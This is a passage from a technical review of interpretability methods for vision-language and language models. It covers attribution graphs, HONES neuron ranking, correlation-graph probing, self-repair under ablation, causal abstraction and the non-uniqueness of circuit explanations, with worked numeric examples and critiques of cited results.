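The researchers trained one transcoder for each layer, with about 164,000 features, at most 48 of them active at a time. Replacing every MLP block with its transcoder gives a *replacement model*, in which each feature reads from one direction of the residual stream and writes to another. The graph also includes an *error node* for each difference between a block's real output and the transcoder's prediction, to show what the transcoder missed.

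Next, they fixed the attention weights and the other non-linear steps at the values they had for one particular prompt. This makes the replacement model linear around that prompt, so the effect of each feature on a later one is a simple product:

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},\qquad w_{s\to t}=d_s^{\top}J_{s\to t}\,e_t.$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature, $d_s$ is the direction it writes to, $e_t$ is the direction the target feature reads from, and $J_{s\to t}$ describes how the layers in between transform the vector. For example, if a feature for planets has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature for Mars, it contributes 2. If the other sources contribute 1.5 and −0.5, the Mars feature receives a total of 3 before its non-linear function. The *attribution graph* contains all these contributions for one prompt, from the input tokens to the possible next words.

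Even after the researchers removed weak links, a graph usually contained hundreds or thousands of features. People then labelled the features, grouped those with similar roles into a single node and added up the links between groups. Features that respond to visual tokens were difficult to label because these tokens have no associated words. The researchers made heat maps from the vision encoder's attention to see which part of the picture each token covered, but these maps sometimes missed the relevant region.

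### What the traced circuits show

For a picture of Mars and the prompt "This is the planet", the graph runs from visual features for planets, through features that combine the planet's appearance with its name, to the word "Mars". Features that combined visual and verbal information appeared only from about layer 20 onward. Features for rockets and space shuttles were also active, though the picture of Mars contained neither. For a picture of a sea otter, a feature for sea lions was also active, probably because the two animals look alike.

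To test the Mars circuit, the researchers suppressed its visual features for Mars in the middle layers and activated Earth features they had found with a picture of Earth. The later features and the output changed to match Earth. This shows that these features can determine the answer in the replacement model. The researchers ran all their interventions on that model and judged the outputs by eye, so the results don't show that the original model reaches "Mars" by the path in the graph. A faithfulness score for the circuits, with a comparison to random features, would be stronger evidence.

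In one trace, Gemma-3-4B incorrectly answered that a hand with six fingers had five. The graph contained a direct path from the image to a feature that combines the look of a hand with the number five, and from there to the token "5". The researchers found no feature for six objects, and the logit for "6" was no higher than for unrelated digits such as "7" or "1". So the model seems to have associated hands with five instead of counting the fingers.

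They suspect that the vision encoder didn't represent the sixth finger clearly enough, but the graph isn't enough to confirm this. The transcoders may instead have learned no feature for six, in which case the information would be in an error node. A probe trained on the encoder's output to distinguish five-fingered hands from six-fingered ones could test their explanation directly.

The graph also doesn't show why the heads attended to particular places, since it treats the attention weights as given. Gandelsman and colleagues' analysis of second-order effects in CLIP has the same limitation. The limitation matters more here, because a model that miscounts fingers may be attending to the wrong part of the hand. Gemma 3 also lets each visual token attend to all the others, including later ones, so its visual tokens can mix more information inside the language model than LLaVA's can.

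### From important heads to the neurons they affect

In *From Heads to Neurons*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026) link attention heads to MLP neurons without training an additional network. Their method, HONES, first finds the heads that matter for a task, then ranks neurons by how much they depend on those heads. They tested it on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B with four tasks that used the same COCO photographs: answering questions, reading text, writing captions and choosing the right caption.

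The procedure has three steps:

1. Replace one head's output with the average output of the other heads in its layer, and measure how much the model's score on the task falls. Call this drop $S_h$. Repeat for every head, and keep the top 30 in LLaVA or 25 in Qwen.
2. Run the intact model and calculate how far each neuron pushes the output towards the right answer.
3. Disrupt each selected head in turn, and measure how much every neuron's push weakens.

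The push is the neuron's direct contribution to the answer at the last position. With $s_n$ for the activation, $v_n$ for the output weights and $u_y$ for the averaged unembedding vector of the answer's tokens, it is

$$c_n=s_n\,(v_n\cdot u_y).$$

The neuron's final score is

$$I_n=\sum_{h}w_h\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big(0,\;c_n-c_n^{(h)}\big)\Big],\qquad w_h=\frac{S_h}{\sum_{h'}S_{h'}},$$

where $c_n^{(h)}$ is the contribution with head $h$ disrupted, the sums run over the selected heads, and the average runs over examples. The maximum with zero means that a neuron gets no credit if its push becomes stronger.

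Suppose two selected heads have weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and the answer is "cat". A neuron contributes 3 to that answer in the intact model, 1 with the first head disrupted and 2.5 with the second disrupted. Its score is $0.75\times2+0.25\times0.5$, or about 1.63. Another neuron contributes 5 in all three runs. It contributes more to "cat", but its score is zero because it doesn't depend on either head. A neuron that is highly active on every input will therefore usually rank low, whereas it would rank high by activation.

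Wang and colleagues ranked the neurons on 7,000 images, then masked the top 1% while the models did the tasks on 3,000 others. The average relative drop in performance was 18.4% in LLaVA and 21.9% in Qwen, compared with 5.3% and 8.2% when they ranked the neurons without the head step. For example, LLaVA's accuracy on questions fell from 65.2% to 47.4%, a relative drop of 27.3%.

Question answering is the best task for comparing HONES with other methods, because it is the only task on which Wang and colleagues tested all of them. The figures for reading text are also suspect, since the three activation-based rankings have exactly the same results in LLaVA and Qwen. The table gives the relative drop in question-answering accuracy after masking 1% of neurons.

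| How they chose the neurons | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| How often they fire | 11.3% | 5.0% |
| Average activation | 6.8% | 22.1% |
| Patching groups of neurons | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| Gradients | 20.8% | 24.5% |
| HONES without the head step | 10.2% | 11.0% |
| HONES with random heads | 9.7% | 13.0% |
| HONES | 27.3% | 36.5% |

The choice of heads matters, since disrupting random heads in LLaVA worked no better than skipping the step. The lead over gradients is smaller than the lead over most activation scores, but still substantial. Wang and colleagues also tested an entropy score that they attribute to Huo and colleagues, and masking the neurons it ranked highest slightly improved Qwen's accuracy. This result is little evidence about Huo and colleagues' method, which selects neurons with *low* entropy across domains, because the version tested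 selects neurons with *high* entropy within one task.

### Neurons that several tasks share

Wang and colleagues grouped the neurons in the four rankings by the tasks for which they were important. Most were important for only one task. In Qwen, masking the neurons important only for questions reduced accuracy on questions by 14.8%, and masking those shared only by questions and caption choice reduced it by 26.0%. Masking the neurons shared by all four tasks reduced it by only 4.1%. The model therefore doesn't seem to depend mainly on one common set of neurons for all its work with pictures.

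In both models, the shared neurons that mattered most for captions also mattered for answering questions and reading text. The researchers suspected that this was because some photographs contained visible words. When they covered those words, the effect of masking these neurons in LLaVA fell from 14.3% to 4.4%, while the effect of masking neurons shared only by questions and captions rose from 5.0% to 11.0%. Which neurons matter for a task can thus depend on what is in the picture as well as on the instruction.

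Wang and colleagues report that the pattern holds on other datasets, but their evidence is doubtful. The largest drops on those datasets are 36.5%, 21.0%, 24.8% and 5.35%, the same as Qwen's four results in the main experiment, even though that experiment masked different neurons and used different pictures. At least one set of figures is probably a copying error.

HONES does not produce a complete circuit either. Step 3 measures how each selected head affects each neuron, but the final score averages these effects over the heads, which discards the links between individual heads and neurons. Keeping the separate values would show, for example, that a neuron for "cat" depends on one head in layer 14 and hardly at all on another in layer 20. Even then, the measured effect could pass through other units between the head and the neuron.

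The method also measures only the direct effect of neurons at the last position on the answer, so it can't find neurons that respond to the cat at a visual token or neurons that act through later heads. Neurons in layers before the first selected head always score zero, because disrupting a head can't change anything earlier in the model.

### Correlations within a layer

Another approach looks at how all units vary together, without first choosing individual ones. In *Structural Graph Probing of Vision–Language Models*, He, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) treated each layer of InternVL3-1B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and LLaVA-1.5-7B as a graph. Their "neurons" are coordinates of a layer's output vector, not the neurons of an MLP block.

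For one picture and question, each coordinate has a value at every token. He and colleagues connected coordinates $i$ and $j$ by the correlation of these values,

$$W_{ij}=\text{corr}(H_i,H_j),$$

where $H_i$ lists the values of coordinate $i$ across all tokens, and kept only the strongest 1% to 20% of the connections. Suppose three coordinates have the values (1, 2, 3, 4), (10, 20, 30, 40) and (4, 3, 2, 1) at four tokens. The first two have a correlation of 1 despite their different sizes, and each has a correlation of −1 with the third. The graph records which coordinates rise and fall together and ignores how large they are.

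The researchers trained two probes on these graphs: a linear probe and a graph neural network, which combines information from connected coordinates. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the graph network scored 67.9% on counting objects in computer-generated scenes, and the linear probe scored 60.2%. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the scores were 96.3% and 92.0%. But the graph network did worse than the linear probe on three of the other five benchmarks in LLaVA.

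So the correlations contain information about the picture, but the evidence is weaker than it may seem. Both probes used the graph, so comparing them doesn't show that correlations reveal anything a probe on the ordinary activations would miss. The researchers also reported the best test score from many rounds of training, which favours whichever probe's score varies more between rounds.

### Testing the most connected coordinates

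He and colleagues then looked for *hubs*, the coordinates with the strongest total connections. The same hubs tended to recur across inputs, especially in the middle layers. Zeroing the top 1% of hubs damaged InternVL3-1B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B more than zeroing random coordinates or those with the largest activations. In InternVL3-1B, either increasing or decreasing the value of a single coordinate in layer 11 reduced accuracy on both colour and counting questions.

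The hubs are causally important, but they may be so for everything the model does. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, two coordinates have extreme values at attention sinks. A few extreme values can dominate a correlation, so such coordinates could easily become hubs. Testing the hubs on prompts without a picture would show whether they have anything to do with vision.

Combining image and text tokens in one graph creates a similar problem. If two coordinates are both high at image tokens and low at text tokens, they will be strongly correlated even if they are unrelated within each group. He et al. also built separate graphs for image and text tokens, but the hubs in those graphs were less stable across inputs.

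He and colleagues tested one link by changing a coordinate in a strongly connected pair. Replacing its values with its partner's did little harm, random values did more, and the partner's values with the sign reversed did the most. They take this as evidence that the relation between the coordinates matters. But strongly correlated coordinates already have similar values, so copying the partner's values may change very little, while reversing their sign changes a lot. The three changes could therefore rank in the same order even if no later unit used the relation. He and colleagues also say that the graphs are not literal wiring diagrams.

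### Comparing the methods

The costs in the table come from different hardware and cover different amounts of work, so they give only a rough idea.

| Method | Cost | Main assumption | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched-task circuits (Nikankin and colleagues) | 200–300 GPU hours for the whole project | Gradients rank the units well | Links between the selected units |
| Attribution graphs (*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*) | About 480 GPU hours for the transcoders, 20 minutes for each graph and about 20 GPU hours to collect examples for labelling its features | Transcoders imitate the MLP blocks closely | Why heads attend where they do |
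| HONES (Wang and colleagues) | 8–10 seconds per example to rank neurons | Important neurons push directly towards the answer | Neurons at visual and question positions |
| Correlation graphs (He and colleagues) | One run per example, then training a probe for each layer | Coordinates that vary together work together | Links between layers and the direction of influence |

For comparison with HONES's times, the gradient method takes about 47 seconds per example in LLaVA and group patching takes 82. HONES's times probably don't include the search for heads, because that search needs one run for each of LLaVA's 1,024 heads on every example. A team has to repeat this search for each task it studies. Transcoders take far longer to set up, but the same set works for every later prompt.

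The methods also differ in how general their results are. An attribution graph describes a single prompt, so a graph for one photograph of Mars may not apply to another. Nikankin and colleagues and Wang and colleagues produce their lists by averaging over many examples of a task. A neuron can rank high on such a list because it is essential for a few pictures or because it helps slightly with all of them. To explain why LLaVA gave a wrong answer about one picture of a cat, a researcher would need to repeat the interventions on that picture.

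## When a finding at one level supports a claim at another

Suppose an experimenter gives LLaVA a photograph of a cat and removes the model's attention heads one at a time, and the model answers "cat" every time. This is a finding about single heads. Using it to draw conclusions about the layers that contain them, where to edit the model, or how the model recognises cats requires further assumptions, and several common ones are false.

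### From parts to the whole

It is tempting to conclude from such an experiment that the heads don't matter for the answer. For two heads, the argument runs as follows:

1. Removing head A leaves the output unchanged, and so does removing head B.
2. A unit contributes nothing if its removal changes nothing.
3. Two heads that contribute nothing separately contribute nothing together.

Take a toy model with the output $y=\min(1,\,a+b)$, where heads A and B supply $a=1$ and $b=1$. The intact model outputs 1. Removing either head alone leaves the output at 1, but removing both reduces it to 0. Here step 1 is correct and step 2 is wrong. This is an old problem in philosophy. Mueller and colleagues build on David Lewis's definition, by which one event depends causally on another only if the first would not have happened without the second. Under this definition, the output of 1 depends on neither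 head, even though at least one must be active to produce it.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because removing two neurons together can have no effect even when removing either one alone has a large effect. If two neurons with $a=b=1$ produce the output $y=a-b$, the intact model gives 0. Removing the first neuron gives −1, removing the second gives 1, and removing both gives 0.

Write $\Delta(S)$ for the drop in output after removing the set of units $S$. The interaction between two units is then

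$$I(A,B)=\Delta(\{A,B\})-\Delta(\{A\})-\Delta(\{B\}).$$

For the two heads this is $1-0-0=1$. For the two neurons it is $0-1-(-1)=0$, so their effects add up if the researcher keeps the signs. Ranking by the absolute size of each effect ignores the signs and puts both neurons at the top.

Real models contain units that work against the output. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) improves CLIP's image representation by ablating heads that harm its performance. In language models, the best-known examples come from indirect object identification, in which GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Some heads, called name movers, copy "Mary" to the output. When researchers ablate them, backup heads start to copy the name instead. *Copy Suppression* (2023) found that "negative heads", which normally make the name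 less likely, also compensate by suppressing it less when the name movers are ablated.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured such self-repair on ordinary text by replacing one head's output with its output on unrelated text. They compared the change in the correct word's logit with the change in the head's own direct contribution:

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}.$$

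If a head contributes 0.5 directly to a logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found this self-repair in models of several families and sizes. It was usually incomplete, and it varied too much between tokens for any fixed correction to work. For some tokens, removing the head raised the logit.

But a small drop doesn't prove that a backup head exists. The model rescales the final vector according to its length, and removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the rescaling enlarges what remains. Suppose the logit is 10, the head supplies 0.5 of it, and the remainder grows by 2%. The new logit is $9.5\times1.02=9.69$, a drop of 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other unit has changed what it does. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to this effect.

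### Redundant heads in vision-language models

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) encountered the same difficulty in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, which studied ten models from the LLaVA, InternVL2.5 and Qwen2-VL families. They asked each model to name the main object in a photograph and blocked one head at a time from using the image by replacing the image's keys and values with averages. In 80% of cases with LLaVA-1.5-7B, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the logit difference.

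They then blocked many different groups of heads and fitted a linear model to the results,

$$\hat\pi(x)=x^{\top}\theta+b,$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if head $i$ can read the image and 0 if it can't, and $\pi$ is the answer's logit, rescaled to 0 with every head blocked and 1 with none blocked. The coefficients $\theta$ estimate each head's contribution across many combinations of other heads. On average, this model explained more than 77% of the variance in all ten VLMs.

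Despite this good fit, another measurement by Kim and colleagues suggests that the heads' contributions don't simply add up. They counted how many top-ranked heads they had to switch on, starting from none, to bring the score above 0.8, and how many they had to switch off, starting from the intact model, to bring it below 0.2. If contributions only added up, the two numbers would be the same, because removing a set of heads worth 0.8 would leave 0.2. The second number was considerably larger, and the gap grew with model size. Other heads can therefore supply part of what the top-ranked ones contribute. Kim and colleagues suggest self-repair as an explanation but did not measure it. Heads that carry the same information all along, as in the toy model, would produce the same gap.

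Token positions can also be redundant. Kim and colleagues found that in LLaVA-1.5-7B, image information reaches both the last position and the marker just before it, which opens the assistant's turn. When they let only three tokens attend to the image, two from this marker and the last token, the model kept 97.7% of the score achieved with its most important heads. This helps explain why Neo and colleagues could not cut off the image by blocking the last position alone.

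The remedy in all these cases is to remove units in groups as well as one at a time.

### From the whole to its parts

Suppose that removing an entire layer changes LLaVA's answer from "cat" to "dog". This shows that the layer's attention heads and MLP block matter together, but not that any one of them is responsible.

Suppose each of the layer's 32 heads adds 0.125 to the lead of "cat" over "dog", and the rest of the model subtracts 2 from it. In the intact model, "cat" leads by $32\times0.125-2=2$. Removing all 32 heads reverses the answer, but removing any one reduces the lead only to 1.875. Changing the answer requires removing at least 17 heads, and any 17 are enough. No single head determines the answer, even though the contributions add up exactly and there are no backup heads or redundancy.

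A layer's effect can exceed that of its best-known heads. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) used patching on GPT-2 small in the task with Mary and John. Patching all 12 heads in layer 9 accounted for 29.4% of the difference between the two runs, while patching seven well-known heads from layers 7 to 9 accounted for 11.7%. Much of layer 9's effect must therefore come from its other heads, or from heads acting together.

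The same caution applies to a group of neurons. When the company Goodfire removed 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B, the model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* changed from "Scar" to "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers had little effect, so the group clearly matters, but perhaps not all 18 neurons do. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested this with groups of 12 neurons in three smaller text models. He used questions with two steps, such as from the film to its main character, Simba, and from Simba to Scar. For each of the 4,096 subsets of each group, he replaced the neurons' activations with those from a question about the first step alone, whose answer is "Simba".

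For *The Lion King*, four neurons were enough to make Qwen3-1.7B prefer "Simba". Llama-3.2-1B needed eight and Gemma-3-1B seven, though Llama and Gemma each needed only one for some other questions. The full group was therefore rarely necessary.

A plot of the effect against the number of units helps distinguish these cases. If one unit carries the effect, the answer changes abruptly whenever a subset includes it. In Yavuz's *Lion King* results, the effect instead built up neuron by neuron and depended on which neurons he chose.

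### From location to control

Developers often want to know where a model stores a fact so that they can correct it. If restoring layer 3's activation brings back the answer "meow", they might conclude that layer 3 stores the fact about cats and is therefore the best place to edit it.

Information can pass through a layer without being stored there. An edit can also succeed in a layer that had nothing to do with the fact, because every layer adds to the same residual stream. For example, if layer 3 gives "meow" a lead of 3 over "moo" and layer 20 contributes nothing to either, editing layer 20 to add 5 to "moo" will reverse the answer.

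In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that the layers where causal tracing located a fact in text models did not predict where editing that fact would work best.

The evidence from multimodal models is mixed. Basu and colleagues' tracing and editing experiments on LLaVA both pointed to early layers, but only on average over many questions. A closer test would check, fact by fact, whether the layers with the strongest tracing effects are also the ones where an edit succeeds. In Venhoff and colleagues' LLaVA models, by contrast, early MLP blocks seemed to contribute little to answers about pictured entities, yet intervening on those blocks repaired some of the failures.

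Researchers can also locate neurons that a model needs and still gain no control over its answer. In another experiment, Yavuz had Qwen3-0.6B choose between two cities in questions about capitals. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the correct answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The result also held on new questions, so by the usual standards he had found the neurons behind the answer.

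But when he gave the same neurons their values from other capital questions, nothing changed, even when the other question's correct option had a different letter. The neurons' activations are almost the same for every question, typically deviating from an average by 0.12, compared with a typical size of 2.53. Like the five neurons that LLaVA-1.5-7B can't do without, they are necessary for the answer but don't determine what it is. Comparing the selected neurons with random ones did not reveal this.

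Even when an intervention produces the intended answer, part of the effect may come from disruption. Patching the full 12-neuron groups in the two-step questions made the models prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. However, patching in activations from unrelated questions also removed most of the correct answer's lead, typically 85% to 92%. These activations weakened "Scar" even though they would not be expected to promote "Simba".

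Chouman and colleagues found a different problem in a small image classifier with ten classes. Filter 81 responds strongly to dogs (a score of 0.92) and weakly to cats (0.31). An early version of their system therefore amplified it when a user asked to turn a dog into a cat. This sometimes made the classifier more confident that it saw a dog. They then used only filters that respond most strongly to the target class. Multiplying the activations of eight such filters by 30 to 70 produced the target class in 76.3% of trials, compared with 58.9% without the rule and 6.7% for random filters.

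Factors that large probably take the filters far outside their normal range, so success doesn't prove that the classifier ordinarily relies on them. Ablation provides better evidence that it does. Setting eight filters for a class to zero reduced accuracy on that class by 38.3 points, compared with 3.6 for random filters. It took three separate experiments to establish that description, normal use and control largely agree for these filters.

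### Matching a coarse description to the neurons

Researchers sometimes want to claim more than that a layer or a group of neurons affects the answer. They may believe that the model follows a certain procedure, for example that it counts the cats in one part of a picture and then adds the rest. *Causal abstraction*, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed for neural networks, is a formal way to test such claims. The researcher writes the procedure as a few variables and specifies a translation $\tau$ from groups of neurons to the values of those variables. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, state the basic requirement as a diagram that amounts to the equation

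$$\tau_{\text{later}}\big(N(h)\big)=G\big(\tau_{\text{earlier}}(h)\big),$$

where $h$ contains the activations of the earlier neurons, $N$ is the network's computation of the later ones, and $G$ is the corresponding step of the procedure. Running the network and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then following the procedure. For a causal match, the two must also agree after interventions.

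Suppose a network has three neurons, $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$, that hold the number of cats in the left, middle and right of a picture, and an output that adds them up. In the coarse description, the network first calculates $P$, the number of cats on the left and in the middle, then adds the number on the right. The translation assigns $P$ to the first two neurons, so $P=h_1+h_2$.

One picture has 1, 2 and 3 cats in the three places, and another has 4, 1 and 0. If we take $P$ from the second picture and keep everything else from the first, the description predicts an answer of $5+3=8$. We then copy the first two neurons' values from the second picture into the network and get $4+1+3=8$, so the description passes. If it had assigned $P$ to the first neuron alone, we would have copied only that value and got $4+2+3=9$, and the description would have failed. *Interchange intervention accuracy*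 measures how closely the predictions match the network's outputs over many such swaps, with 1 for a perfect match.

In this precise sense, a claim about something large can be true of smaller units. No single neuron holds $P$, but every statement about $P$ translates into one about two neurons, and the swaps test whether the translation works. Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers need a simplification of this kind because the full graph of a network's computations is too large to understand.

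More than one description can get a perfect score. Let $Q$ be the number of cats in the middle and on the right, and suppose the network calculates $Q$ first and then adds the left. Taking $Q$ from the second picture predicts $1+1=2$. Copying the second and third neurons from that picture also gives $1+1+0=2$, and the prediction will match the result for any pair of pictures. This description therefore passes as well, even though the network adds all three numbers at once and calculates neither $P$ nor $Q$ first.

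### From one adequate explanation to the only one

When an explanation reproduces a model's behaviour and passes every intervention, we can conclude that it describes how the model works only if no incompatible explanation would pass the same tests. Méloux and colleagues checked whether this condition holds in networks small enough to search exhaustively.

One of these networks had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. They then searched in two directions:

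- Starting from the network, they ran every possible part of it as if it were a complete network. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. On average, there were 535.8 consistent ways to interpret a circuit's neurons as logic gates.
- Starting from the procedure, they took two ways of computing XOR and looked for groups of neurons that matched the intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, and both procedures had at least one.

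As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions.

One reply is that explanations don't have to be unique to be useful. If two circuits both predict which photographs LLaVA will mislabel, a developer can use either. Méloux and colleagues consider this position coherent, as long as researchers say that their goal is prediction or control. It is less reassuring when someone relies on an explanation for unusual inputs, because two explanations that agreed in every test may make different predictions there.

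Another reply is to adopt stricter criteria for explanations. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't leave a single explanation in these experiments, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a different explanation. They think it more promising to require that an explanation account for the whole network, including the parts outside the circuit. They also consider that there may be no single right explanation. Classical mechanics, for example, has two formulations that posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

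Critics can also object that large models trained on rich data may not behave like tiny ones trained on XOR. Méloux and colleagues reply that someone would have to show why the problem should disappear in those models. They found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a somewhat larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

Evidence from pretrained language models partly supports them. In Yavuz's two-step questions, two non-overlapping subsets of neurons could each change the model's preference in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. This happened more often when the model's initial preference for the right answer was small, though he chose the cutoff for "small" after seeing some of the results. In vision-language models, Nikankin and colleagues' swaps at the question's positions also suggest that more than one set of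 units can perform the same task.

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied the analysis instead of the model. He searched GPT-2 small for the circuit behind the task with Mary and John, using thousands of combinations of published settings, such as ablation methods and measures of success. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median pair shared only 4% of their links. About 48% of the circuits lay mainly in early layers and 44% mainly in late ones, so two competent researchers could easily publish contradictory claims about where the model does this task.

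Mahale tested whether circuits with different parts carry out the same computation, and found that their behaviour agreed hardly more than chance would predict (a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement). Two circuits that both reproduced the model's answers would have to agree with each other, so many of his circuits are probably poor explanations rather than rival good ones. They weren't arbitrary, though, since circuits of a given size led to more consistent claims than random circuits of that size.

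To choose between rival explanations, a researcher has to find an intervention for which their predictions differ. In the toy model with two heads, "add $a$ and $b$ and cap the sum at 1" gives the same output as "take the larger" as long as both values are 0 or 1. If the researcher sets both to 0.4, the first procedure gives 0.8 and the second gives 0.4. But the heads may never take such a value in ordinary use, in which case the distinction doesn't affect predictions of ordinary behaviour.

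### Size of unit and kind of explanation

"Level" also has an older meaning in the study of brains, unrelated to the size of a unit. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished what a system computes, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. A cash register, the example used by He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), computes sums. It may do so by adding decimal digits from right to left and carrying, and either gears or a chip can carry out those steps. These researchers argue that work on neural networks has concentrated on the parts and relatively neglected what the networks compute.

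It is natural to assign neurons to the last of Marr's levels and the whole model to the first, and He, Achterberg and colleagues do list the study of neurons under implementation. But a researcher can ask all three questions about a unit of any size:

| Question | One neuron | A whole model |
|---|---|---|
| What does it compute? | Does neuron 244 in CLIP detect spiders, or anything with a spider theme? | Does Gemma-3-4B count the fingers on a hand, or give the usual number? |
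| By what procedure? | Does the neuron add up evidence from shapes and printed words, or take the stronger of the two? | Does Molmo-7B go through the boats one by one, or estimate the total at once? |
| In which parts? | Which weights and earlier channels supply the neuron's input? | Which modules and layers carry the picture to the answer? |

Finding a neuron in Gemma-3-4B that responds to the number five would not show whether the model counts, and a perfect score on pictures of hands would not show whether it counts the fingers one by one. Both questions are about how the model reaches its answer, and studying larger or smaller units won't necessarily answer them.

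Answers at different levels constrain one another, as He, Achterberg and colleagues emphasise. For example, LLaVA's visual positions can't receive information from the question. This rules out any procedure in which the visual tokens inside the language model first select the object that the question asks about, but it leaves many others open.

### Heads that fit the description

One kind of evidence about attention heads may not support another kind of claim about them. Chouman and colleagues wrote a structured description of each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, including where it attends and how its activity relates to that of other heads. A search system then retrieved the heads whose descriptions best matched a question. For the task with Mary and John, the top 30 included five of the seven well-known heads.

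The descriptions were much worse at identifying heads with a causal role. Patching the top seven retrieved heads accounted for 3.7% of the difference between the two runs, compared with about 5% for seven random heads and 11.7% for the seven well-known heads. None of the six parts of the description, tested separately, retrieved heads with a significantly larger causal effect than random heads.

The descriptions can still help to narrow the search. The 30 retrieved heads together accounted for 40.9% of the difference, compared with 23.3% for 30 random heads. Chouman and colleagues warn that the high figure reflects the size of the set, but the random sets were just as large, so size can't explain the gap. On four other measures of GPT-2's behaviour, ablating retrieved heads had 2 to 4.5 times the effect of ablating random ones. For this task, however, the descriptions could not replace patching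 the heads themselves.
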